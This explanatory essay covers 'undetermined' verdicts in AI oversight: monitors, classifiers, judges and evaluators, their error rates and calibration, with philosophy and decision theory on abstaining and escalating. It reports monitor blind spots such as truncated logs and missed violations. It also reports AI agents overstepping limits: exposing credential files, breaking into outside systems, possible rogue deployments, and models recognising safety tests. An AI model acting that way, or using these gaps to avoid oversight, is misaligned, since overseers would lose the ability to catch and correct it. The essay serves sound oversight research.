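# The "could not determine" verdict in AI oversight

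## How AI systems are checked and what a verdict is

In AI oversight, software, other AI models and people check AI systems for behaviour that could do harm. The tools used for this mostly report one of two verdicts on a case, pass or fail. Sometimes the evidence establishes neither, and a tool can then report an undetermined verdict, under a label such as "inconclusive", "cannot assess" or "unknown".

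An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Suppose a company tells one to delete old test databases. The agent lists the databases on the server, picks one and deletes it. A second AI model then reviews the transcript and must mark it "safe" or "unsafe" on a form with only those two boxes. The log keeps only the first 2,000 characters of each tool's output, which cuts off the line stating whether the deleted database held test data or live customer records. The transcript would be identical in either case, so even a highly skilled reviewer couldn't tell from it whether the agent did its job or made a disastrous mistake.

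Real logs have this defect. *Harness or Model?* (2026), a comparison of the software that surrounds coding agents, kept only 2,000-character previews of tool results. The researchers therefore could not determine whether a 30,000-byte cap on tool output had ever taken effect in their runs. They withdrew their earlier reading and called the test inconclusive.

A model that cannot answer "could not determine" picks another answer even when it lacks the evidence. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text and silently drops anything past its limit of 512 tokens (word fragments). When the decisive passage was beyond the limit, Laya was right 26.4% of the time, compared with 27.0% for blind guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57, the same as when the passage was within the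 limit. Laya is not a safety tool and the documents were synthetic, so the percentages will not carry over to monitors. But monitors should be open to the same failure, because a model that computes its answer from a shortened text has nothing in its input to show what is missing.

### Five kinds of tool

A monitor is a system, usually an AI model, that reviews what another AI does and flags possible problems. It reads a transcript of the agent's instructions and actions, sometimes with the results that came back. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes how monitors at leading AI companies review transcripts after the fact, and how human reviewers then examine the flagged ones and decide how to respond. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from Anthropic, the developer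 of the Claude models. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review only about 50 of those.

Other monitors work live. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that rules on a coding agent's riskier commands before they run, so that the user doesn't have to click "approve", and software acts on each verdict immediately.

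A safety classifier has the narrower job of labelling single inputs or outputs, such as a question about a pathogen or the model's reply to it, as allowed or disallowed. Software can block the reply immediately, and staff who investigate misuse may read the conversation later. A related method has the model label its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a short instruction after each of Claude's responses prompts it to give a safety assessment, including a priority score for human review. This method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement between the two tools, so it excludes any harm that the stronger one missed.

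A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For example, researchers collect activations from honest work and from sabotage, then train the probe to tell them apart. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies probes to sabotage and to deception that the model never puts into words. The probe outputs a number, and the developer running the model decides what that number triggers, perhaps an alert or a review by a larger monitor.

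A judge is an AI model that grades another model's outputs. Researchers use the grades to rank models and developers use them in training, so sometimes nobody looks at the individual verdicts. Judges can also be missing evidence, as with the cut-off log. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge that sees only the text it is given may lack the fact that settles the case, such as whether a file really changed or whether a drug dose matches current prescribing information. Its verdict then rests on its prior assumptions.

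Evaluators are organisations or teams that test a whole model and report on its risk. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts what they measure into capabilities (what a model can do when pushed), propensities (what it tends to do by default) and control (whether safeguards hold when the model works against them). Companies use the results to decide whether to keep developing or releasing a model. METR, an independent evaluator, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Its verdict, which is not clearly a pass or a fail, was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

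Evaluators can also examine the other tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that they check whether a company's flagged cases reach the right reviewers in time to prevent harm. Such work is expensive. When METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reviewed a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, the on-site work took six days instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000.

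### From evidence to action

All five kinds of tool follow the same steps. The tool turns evidence into a score, the verdict depends on which side of a threshold the score falls, and a person or program acts on the verdict. In an evaluator's report, the score and threshold may be expert judgments without numbers.

A check can go wrong at the start if the checker does not receive the evidence it needs. *SCOUT* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes a case in which the screenshots did not show which files an agent had affected. A checker that could inspect the machine found that the agent had made hidden credential databases readable by every user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar repair to the company's live monitor, which now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that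 could discard unsaved work.

More evidence does not always help, though. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test suite for agents, gave a judge the transcripts of 27 safety violations, and the judge missed 12. Given the complete server logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms on 50 clean cases. The problem there was how the judge read the evidence. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) traces each failure of its monitors to the selection of files, the presentation of the evidence or the model's judgment. So only some wrong verdicts occur in cases where the evidence was insufficient to determine the answer.

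A numeric score can hide whether a monitor was unsure because the action was ambiguous or because evidence was missing. *Telling FIBS* includes a prompt that has the monitor give a score from 0, certainty that the agent did nothing beyond the user's task, to 100, certainty that it did something the user had not asked for. The scale has no separate value for missing evidence, so a 50 may stand for an ambiguous action that was fully visible or for one that would be clear if its key line were not missing.

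The choice of threshold depends partly on staffing. One of the monitor prompts in *Back to Basics* (2026) states that human attention is limited, so flagging every conversation is not an option. A company with ten reviewers can set a lower threshold than a company with one, so the same transcript with the same score could fail at the first company and pass at the second.

### Errors, base rates and calibration

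A false alarm is a fail verdict on a harmless case, and a miss is a pass verdict on a real violation. Moving the threshold for a fail verdict usually reduces one and increases the other. Anthropic's two-stage live monitor is an example. Its first stage, a fast filter tuned to err toward blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. With both stages running, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%.

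The chance that a flag is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that are real violations. The table applies Anthropic's error rates to 100,000 actions, using base rates invented for illustration.

| Tool and base rate | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages, 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
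| Fast filter alone, 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 7 | about 8,490 | 1% |
| Both stages, 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |

The first and last rows describe the same tool. Where violations are rare, five in six of its flags are false, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,900, so most of the reassurance comes from the low risk before the check.

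The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. A miss rate also depends as much on the violations tested as on the tool, and later tests of the same monitor on other material gave rates of 11% and 7%.

Real base rates can be far lower than those in the table. Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts in its September 2026 assessment of cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search turned up the four incidents the company already knew about.

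Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Of the actions that a well-calibrated monitor scores at 17%, about 17 in every hundred turn out to be dangerous. A suspicion score of 70 can't be read as a 70% probability until someone has compared the scores with outcomes, and the comparison holds only for cases like those in the sample. Laya shows how calibration can fail. Khan and T took a version of the model fine-tuned on long documents and accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9. Among accepted answers, 18% were wrong when the decisive passage was in view and 65% were wrong when it had been cut. A developer who had set that threshold on short documents would have had no warning of these error rates.

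Perfect calibration would not be enough for a monitor to determine whether a deleted database held customer records. If half of all transcripts of such deletions hide a loss of customer records, a monitor that reports a 50% chance of loss every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which transcripts hide one.

### Verdict and action

A verdict is a report about a case, while an action is what somebody does next. There is always an action, because waiting counts as one, and the agent keeps working while a flag sits in a queue. A verdict, however, does not have to settle the case. For example, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) presents an audit tool that checks whether the records of a safety test are enough to reconstruct the decision a safety claim depends on, and the tool can return "insufficient evidence".

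Many tools blur the distinction in their wording. The fast filter in Anthropic's live monitor answers "yes" to block or "no" to allow, so one word is both the finding and the order. After a block, the agent normally receives the refusal and looks for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. A verdict can also lead to no action. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one internal setting disabled both blocking and logging, so flagged traffic reached no reviewer.

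If the monitor in the database case had "could not determine" as a third possible verdict, it could report that the evidence is missing past character 2,000. The company would still have to decide what to do. It could escalate the case, which means passing it to a stronger tool or a person, here someone with access to the server. If nobody can settle the case in time, the company applies a default, which is the action it takes when a case is still undetermined and something must be done. One possible default is to freeze all further deletions.

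Escalating a decision to a person does not guarantee a better answer. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine approval requests, and 13.6% of them caught it. The automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because the projects were not their own, but their catch rate also fell during sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

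A monitor without a "could not determine" verdict has to count an undetermined case as a pass or a fail. Anthropic's live monitor does this by design. It never receives tool outputs, because they may contain planted instructions. When an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, Anthropic concedes that the monitor cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up. The monitor's instructions treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so doubt about permission counts as a fail. This is sensible where a wrong block usually leads to just one retry. However, a tally of passes and fails does not distinguish such a block from one on an obvious theft of data.

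One question is whether "could not determine" should be a separate verdict. A sceptic can argue that a calibrated probability already contains everything a decision needs, and that a third verdict mostly lets the judge avoid hard calls. The reply is that a 50% caused by an ambiguous act and a 50% caused by a missing log line call for different next steps, because fetching the log may resolve the second but will not help with the first. Another question is how developers can calibrate a tool to give this verdict at the right times, so that it neither abstains too often to be useful nor guesses when it should abstain. A third is how counting undetermined cases as passes or failures affects error rates, test scores and release decisions, when the people who rely on those totals cannot see how the cases were counted.

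## What "could not determine" can mean

An undetermined verdict can have five causes: the evidence is missing or not yet available, the criterion is ambiguous for this case, the case lies outside the tool's scope, the tool failed, or the test was invalid. Each cause needs a different response.

### Five causes and their remedies

In the database case, evidence is missing because the log broke off before the relevant line. The reviewer should fetch that line or, if the agent is still working, wait. *Agent-as-a-Judge* recommends that judges gather missing evidence themselves, by inspecting the system the agent worked on or looking up facts. Contradictory evidence is also a case of missing evidence. If an agent reports that it made a backup but the server shows none, the reviewer lacks whatever would explain the mismatch.

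A search that finds nothing is harder to classify. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for writing checkable rules for companies' agents, marks each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty (the search worked and found nothing), failed or out of date. An empty search for customer complaints shows that nobody complained only if the database covers every channel that customers use. The rules therefore specify, for each source, whether an empty result counts as a "no". A failed search never counts as a "no", because otherwise software that had lost contact with its sensors could report that there was no outage.

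The criterion itself can be ambiguous. For example, a company forbids its agents to share personal data, and one of them sends a supplier a customer's order number. The monitor already has the whole transcript, so more evidence won't help. Somebody has to decide whether an order number is personal data. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how such cases distort the testing of LLM judges. Instructions to agents can be ambiguous too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes the request "Clean up my Gmail", which might mean archiving messages or deleting them.

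Whoever writes a rule can sometimes remove an ambiguity in advance by splitting the question. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has the judge consider separately whether the agent stayed within what the user permitted and whether the act was itself unsafe. A dangerous act that the user requested then gets two clear answers, although both still count toward a single score.

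A case can be outside a tool's scope, as when a safety classifier trained on English conversations receives a string of genetic code. The classifier will return a score, but nothing in its training supports it. Even conformal prediction, which guarantees a limit on a tool's error rate, loses that guarantee on cases unlike those in the calibration sample. The response is to send the case to a tool designed for such material.

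Tool failures include timeouts, unreadable output and refusals to grade. The response is to run the tool again and, if that doesn't work, to repair or replace it. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), which tests agents on questions about patients' health records, gives its judge one chance to reformat an invalid verdict but never reruns the judge after a valid one. Otherwise, a developer could resample valid verdicts until the judge gave the preferred answer. The agents being tested may answer that a question can't be settled from the records, but a failed query or a cut-off preview isn't enough to support that answer.

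*Composition Collapse* (2026), which tests whether models can combine facts they know, grades "insufficient evidence" as right or wrong, like any other answer, and marks unreadable output as wrong. The second rule did little harm there because at least 99% of the answers in its main format were complete. It would matter more for a judge that often refused to grade violent transcripts, because its failures would be concentrated in the most serious cases.

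Finally, a test can run without a fault and still not measure what its designers intended. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined tasks in which AI agents answer questions from gene data. On tasks that named the genes, Claude Opus 5.5 was right 97% of the time with the data and 90% of the time without it. When the researchers disguised the names, its accuracy without the data was only 40%, so it had presumably relied on what it already knew about those genes. A high score on the named tasks therefore does not establish that the model can reason from data, and repeating those tasks would not help.

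The remedy for an invalid test is to change it. One change in the same study added an answer option stating that the data were insufficient. Claude models then still gave the original answer 31% of the time on tasks with the evidence withdrawn, down from 77%. Safety tests can also become invalid when the model recognises them as tests, which is partly why the evaluator Apollo Research gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6.

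### Findings that resemble an undetermined verdict

A middling confidence, like a 50 on a monitor's suspicion scale, may or may not mean that the tool could not decide. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), one judge audits customer-support agents but sees only the agent's goal and its final reply. It must decide whether the agent was at fault, even if it has no relevant evidence, and give a confidence between 0.5, "a coin flip", and 1.0. The judge is instructed not to treat steps it cannot see as evidence of failure, but its false-alarm rate was 33%. A judge prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026) is more restrictive and accepts only TRUE or FALSE.

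A judge that declares a tie between two answers has found them equally good, which an undecided judge has not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) distinguishes the two by the effect of a small improvement, which breaks a tie but may not resolve indecision. If two medical answers are equally good, correcting a spelling mistake in one makes it the better answer. But a judge that is undecided because it cannot check the dose in either answer will still be undecided after the correction.

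"Partly harmful" and "low severity" are findings too. A reply may contain sound first-aid advice and one dangerous dose, and a reviewer can establish both. An agent may open a file it didn't need, a minor violation that a reviewer can confirm from the log. The severity of a violation is separate from the strength of the evidence for it, but a single scale from 1 to 5 combines the two, so a judge may give a 3 to a catastrophe it only suspects. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* guards against this by letting a severe finding force a high risk score only if, among other conditions, the judge directly observed the risky act and checked the evidence against the finding.

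That judge also receives a log of passages that an earlier filter selected. According to the prompt, an empty log means only that the filter found nothing to select, and does not prove safety. A case that nobody has examined has no verdict yet, so it should count as neither undetermined nor a pass.

### Suspended judgement

Philosophers similarly distinguish suspending judgement from having no opinion. McGrath notes in *Being Neutral* that they generally accept a neutral third option besides belief and disbelief, and do not equate it with merely lacking an attitude. Jane Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* (2013) argues for this view by ruling out attempts to define suspension as a lack of belief plus some further condition.

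Lacking a belief about a question is not enough to count as suspending judgement about it. Cavemen had no belief about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they had not suspended judgement about it. Having considered the question as well is still not enough. Friedman imagines a reader who starts to wonder whether Friedman's mother once sat on a jury, but drops the question when the plumber calls him over. He has considered it and has no belief, but he stopped before suspending judgement. Deliberately resisting belief is not enough either, because somebody terrified of spiders may avoid all beliefs about spiders' eyesight simply to avoid thinking about spiders.

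The last candidate is a lack of belief based on reasons about the evidence. Friedman describes a man who is agnostic about Martians because there is no way to find out whether they exist. NASA then announces a test that can settle the question but has no results yet. The man's original reason no longer holds, but he is still agnostic, so that reason cannot be part of what makes him agnostic. Friedman concludes that suspension requires an attitude of indecision towards the question itself. A person can have this attitude while leaning to one side, so a monitor could in principle report both a 70% suspicion and a "could not determine" verdict.

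Masny, in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, disagrees with this account and tentatively proposes that a person suspends judgement when she believes she has no belief either way, is right about that, and intends to reach a judgement. On Masny's account, a reviewer who closes a case for good because the log no longer exists has not suspended judgement, though on Friedman's she may have.

The distinction is useful even if the tool has no attitudes. An undetermined verdict should record that the tool examined the case and could not decide it, whereas a timeout leaves a blank, much as the plumber's call did. Ambiguous criteria fit Friedman's account badly for a different reason. She holds that someone who thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether Rick is tall is not agnostic about his height. Likewise, if a privacy rule leaves open whether an order number is personal data, the reviewer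 isn't ignorant of the answer, because there is no answer until somebody extends the rule. A single label for all five causes covers quite different states, which is a good reason to report the cause along with the verdict.

### Two coins

The standard reply to a sceptic who thinks a probability is enough uses two coins, which Schoenfield (2017) calls Fair Coin and Mystery Coin in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*. A person knows that the first coin is fair, but knows only that the second's chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. The probability of heads is 0.5 for the fair coin, and averaging over the possible chances gives 0.5 for the mystery coin too, even though the person knows almost nothing about that coin's chance of landing heads.

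The philosopher James M. Joyce considers it irrational to assign 0.5 to the mystery coin, because a person who does so treats the other possible chances as if the evidence had ruled them out. Joyce would represent the person's belief by a set of probabilities covering the range from 0.05 to 0.95. This approach, called imprecise probability, shows the difference in evidence by giving the fair coin a single point and the mystery coin a wide interval.

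Bayesians reply that ordinary probabilities already capture the difference in how they change with further evidence. Suppose the mystery coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything between 5% and 95%. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the next toss rises from 50% to 63.5%, and after ten heads in a row it is 87%. For the coin known to be fair, it stays at 50%.

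This reply works for someone who has the whole probability model. A developer who receives only "0.5" from a monitor can't tell how much the number would change if the missing log line were found. The monitor would have to report that too, perhaps as a range or as a note that the line is missing. But the width of a range does not measure how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one reporting that a coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is biased towards tails. The resulting range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence.

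Some philosophers also object to imprecise probability as a theory of rational belief. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability of rain is the interval from 10% to 80%. This person is offered two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't, and the second wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the second bet is unfavorable if the probability of rain is 10%, and the first is unfavorable if it is 80%, so on the most natural rules the person may refuse both and give up the guaranteed $5. Elga considers this plainly irrational. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that the argument assumes too much and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

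Schoenfield objects on grounds of accuracy. Under a few conditions on how to score beliefs numerically, every imprecise belief about the mystery coin has a precise alternative that is at least as accurate however the coin lands. If rationality is only about accuracy, it cannot require the imprecise belief. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses another objection, called inertia. A person who starts with too wide a set of probabilities can remain ambivalent even as evidence arrives. A monitor designed this way might never stop abstaining.

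These objections concern how a rational person should represent and act on the difference between our evidence about the two coins. None of them shows that the evidence is the same. A Bayesian can accept a monitor that reports a precise 0.5 together with the reason for it.

### What a log can settle

Computer scientists have an exact definition of an undetermined verdict in runtime verification, where a program checks a running system against a formal rule. The evidence is a finite trace, meaning the sequence of states observed so far. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three verdicts:

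- true, if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the rule;
- false, if no possible continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, if some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

Their example is a rule that a program must not start threads (tasks that run in parallel) before it finishes initialising. The trace permanently violates the rule if a thread starts first, and permanently satisfies it if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, the verdict is inconclusive and the monitor should keep running. With only two verdicts, a monitor could not distinguish a rule the program has satisfied from one it may still break.

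Many safety rules, such as "never delete live data", can be broken by a single action, but no log can prove that an agent that can still act will always obey them. A pass on such a rule means that no violation has occurred so far.

Other rules can't be settled either way. For example, a rule might require an agent to check in with its supervisor infinitely often. After any finite log, the agent might go on checking in forever or never do so again. Bauer and colleagues call a trace "ugly" once no further observation could settle the rule, and the monitor can then stop with the question still open. An earlier design grouped these traces with those that had satisfied the rule, because neither could lead to a detectable violation, and so it counted undetermined cases as passes. The practical remedy is to rewrite the rule, for instance to require a check-in every hour, which an hour of silence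 would violate.

Limits on what a monitor can see can also leave it permanently unable to reach a verdict. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) gives such monitors a separate verdict, "undefined", for traces that the monitor could not settle however they continued. For example, if a logger always drops the line the monitor needs, waiting won't help and somebody has to change the logger.

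Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that the third verdict marks the absence of a truth value and is not a truth value itself. An evaluator therefore can't combine two undetermined verdicts by a fixed formula, and has to look at what would settle each claim. For example, before a run begins, "the network will be on at some point" and "the network will be off at some point" are both undetermined. But the claim that at least one of them holds is already true, because the network must start either on or off. If the second statement is instead "the alarm will be off at some point", the combined claim is undetermined too.

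### A case with two causes

*AgentAbstain* gives each scenario a single reason not to act, which makes the test easier to interpret, but real cases can have several at once. Suppose the company in the database example told its agent to delete old test databases but never said whether a copy of real customer records made for testing counts as one. The log still breaks off before the line that describes the database's contents. The verdict then depends on both the missing evidence and the ambiguous criterion.

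| What the missing line would show | If copies of real records count as test data | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Invented data | Pass | Pass |
| A copy of real customer records, made for testing | Pass | Fail |
| Live customer records | Fail | Fail |

The definition from runtime verification extends to this case. A monitor should report a pass only if every remaining possibility leads to a pass, and a fail only if every one leads to a fail. Here the table contains both passes and fails, so the verdict is undetermined.

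The table also shows what to do first. Fetching the line settles the case in the first and last rows, whatever the company thinks about copies. A ruling on copies can't settle the case on its own, because each column contains both a pass and a fail. So the monitor should name both causes and request the log line first. A form that let it tick only one cause would leave out the other. If the line no longer exists, the company can still rule on copies for future deletions, but the present case will remain undetermined and the company will have to apply its default.

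## When a third verdict improves a decision

Any default is sometimes wrong, and the mistakes cause losses. An undetermined verdict therefore improves a decision only if it leads to a step with smaller losses than guessing. Decision theory gives a way to calculate when it does.

### Chow's rule

Researchers in pattern recognition have long studied classifiers with a "reject option", which lets them decline to answer. C. K. Chow described the best rule for deciding when to decline in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970).

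Suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, a right verdict has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of c. If the most likely verdict has probability q of being right, giving it has an expected loss of 1 − q. Abstaining is therefore better when q is below 1 − c.

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as an error, the tool should abstain unless it is more than 80% sure. If abstaining is at least half as bad as an error, a tool choosing between two verdicts gains nothing from it, because the more likely verdict is right at least half the time.

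A monitor with c = 0.2 should pass a case when the probability of a violation is below 0.2, fail it when the probability is above 0.8, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) shows that two ordinary classifiers can together apply this rule. One reports a violation when the probability is above 0.2, the other when it is above 0.8, and the monitor abstains when they disagree.

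### Unequal costs

The abstention band in that example is centred on one half because both kinds of error cost the same. In AI oversight they rarely do. Suppose a live monitor has to rule on an agent's command to delete a database, and p is the probability that the deletion would be a violation. The expected costs are:

- for passing the command, p times the cost of a miss;
- for blocking it, (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm;
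- for sending it to a reviewer who is always right, the price of the review, r.

Suppose a miss costs $1,000, a false alarm costs $10 and a review costs $2, and let p be the probability that an action should be blocked. Passing the action has an expected cost of 1,000p dollars, so review is cheaper when p is above 0.002. Blocking it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p) dollars, so review is cheaper when p is below 0.8. A company without reviewers should switch from passing to blocking where these two expected costs are equal, at p = 10/1,010, or about 0.0099.

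Review saves the most, $7.90, at that cut of p = 0.0099, where passing and blocking each cost $9.90. At p = 0.5 it saves only $3, because blocking costs $5. The command most worth escalating is therefore 99% likely to be harmless. A monitor that abstained only near p = 0.5 would miss the cases where abstention is most useful.

The $9.90 is also the most a review can be worth at these costs. If a review costs more than that, perhaps because reviewers are scarce, the band disappears and the company should use the single cut.

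Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, tested a diabetes classifier with seven sets of penalties. The penalty for abstaining was that of a second classification by another system. In four of the seven settings, the rule never abstained. In the other three, it abstained on a band of scores that widened from 0.20–0.25 to 0.10–0.90 as the penalties for errors rose. With the widest band, the classifier abstained on 70% of the diabetic cases and 57% of the healthy ones. This still gave a better total result than deciding every case, but most patients needed another test.

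### When the reviewer can be wrong

Doctors face a similar choice with fallible tests. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) compares withholding treatment, testing, and treating without a test, and derives the two probabilities of disease at which the best option changes. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives formulas for these thresholds that also apply to a monitor if blocking replaces treatment.

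Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer catches a share s of violations and clears a share h of harmless cases. Review is worthwhile between these values of p:

- lower limit: ((1 − h)F + r) / ((1 − h)F + sM)
- upper limit: (hF − r) / (hF + (1 − s)M)

With a perfect reviewer, the formulas again give 0.002 and 0.8. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on both kinds of case, the band shrinks to between 0.0033 and 0.064. The table shows the expected costs if the company follows the reviewer's answer.

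| Probability of a violation | Pass | Block | Perfect review | Review that is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1.00 | $9.99 | $2.00 | $3.10 |
| 0.01 | $10.00 | $9.90 | $2.00 | $3.99 |
| 0.05 | $50.00 | $9.50 | $2.00 | $7.95 |
| 0.5 | $500.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | $52.50 |
| 0.9 | $900.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | $92.10 |

At p = 0.5 the 90% reviewer isn't worth the $2. Even if the reviewer clears the command, the probability of a violation falls only to 10%, about ten times the cutoff of 0.0099, so the company should block the command either way.

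The value of further information is the expected cost of the best action now, minus the expected cost of the best action once the answer is in. It is zero if no possible answer would change the action. In Böttcher and Felder's model, the value is greatest at the cut that would be used without review, where it equals $9.90 × (s + h − 1) in this example. A $2 review is therefore never worthwhile unless s + h − 1 is at least about 0.2. The testers in Anthropic's study of approval requests caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so their s + h − 1 would have been only 0.136 even if they had approved every harmless one. If a reviewer gets the same truncated log as the monitor, s + h − 1 is zero for those cases and the review has no value.

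A reviewer's average accuracy can also overstate their accuracy on escalated cases, because people may struggle with the same transcripts that confused the monitor. When Böttcher and Felder combine several medical tests, they assume that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition, but they acknowledge that real results may be correlated. A company should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases rather than on a random sample.

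Treating a reviewer's answer as a plain yes or no causes the opposite mistake, too little review. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the medical model recommends too little testing when it reduces graded results to positive and negative. A reviewer who can answer "almost certainly harmless" might be worth asking even at p = 0.5, because that answer could lower the probability of harm below the cutoff.

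The same reasoning applies to an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. According to *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent that has finished its work should escalate if its chance of being right is below the stronger model's reliability minus the ratio of the penalty for escalating to the penalty for an error. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and the penalty for escalating is 5% of the penalty for an error, the agent should escalate when it is less than 85% sure. If the stronger model were always right, the threshold would be 95%, as in Chow's rule.

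### The redundancy argument

The case against a third verdict has four premises:

1. The tool reports a calibrated probability that the case is a violation.
2. The costs of a miss and a false alarm are known, and are the same for everyone who uses the report.
3. Only two actions are available, such as passing and blocking.
4. Apart from the costs, nothing but the probability bears on which action is best.

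If all four hold, a third verdict adds nothing. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that with two classes and two actions, any reasonable set of costs reduces to a single probability threshold. The best action can go against the more probable class. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

A third verdict can even do harm under these premises. Suppose the monitor reports "undetermined" whenever p is between 0.005 and 0.05, and the company blocks all such commands by default. Blocking a command with p = 0.006 has an expected cost of $9.94, while passing it has an expected cost of $6. If the monitor had reported p instead, the company could have made the cheaper choice.

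The argument is valid, so the dispute is about how often its premises are true.

Premise 3, that the company has only two actions, is usually false, since it can often wait, fetch more evidence or ask somebody. A third action such as review is useful, but the company doesn't need a separate verdict to choose it. It can set two thresholds on the same probability and send a case to review when the probability falls between them.

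**The cause of the uncertainty.** Premise 4 becomes a problem once several further actions exist. Suppose two deletion commands both have p = 0.3. For the first, an automatic query costing 10 cents would retrieve the missing log line and resolve the uncertainty. For the second, the line no longer exists. Blocking either command costs $7. The query reduces the expected cost to 10 cents for the first command but would be wasted on the second. Because p is the same for both, it isn't enough to decide when to send the query.

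*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the case resembles training examples that had different labels. In novelty rejection, it resembles little or nothing in the training data. A common method, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses, is to abstain when the highest class probability is below a threshold. This works for ambiguous cases, but a classifier may assign a probability of 0.99 to one class in a novel case, and it will then not abstain.

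**Different costs.** The sceptic's position is stronger when premise 2 fails. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which concerns content moderation, calculates the cost of human review from the time it takes and the reviewers' hourly pay, both of which differ between companies. The cost of a miss may differ even more. For a company that runs its agents only on disposable data, a miss might cost $20 instead of $1,000, which would make the review band 0.1 to 0.8. A command with p = 0.05 should go to review at the company with live records and pass at the one with disposable data. A bare "undetermined" based on one company's costs would leave the other without the probability it needs to decide.

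This objection applies only to verdicts that depend on costs. The undetermined verdict of runtime verification depends only on which outcomes are still possible, so companies with different costs can all use it.

**Uncalibrated scores.** Premise 1 often fails as well. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and abstentions when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the larger a constant bias in a model's confidence, the higher the expected cost. They also tested eight language models, none among today's strongest, on decisions such as whether a loan would be approved or a comment labelled toxic. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. In 66% of the combinations of model and condition,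 the model overestimated its accuracy.

Averages can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

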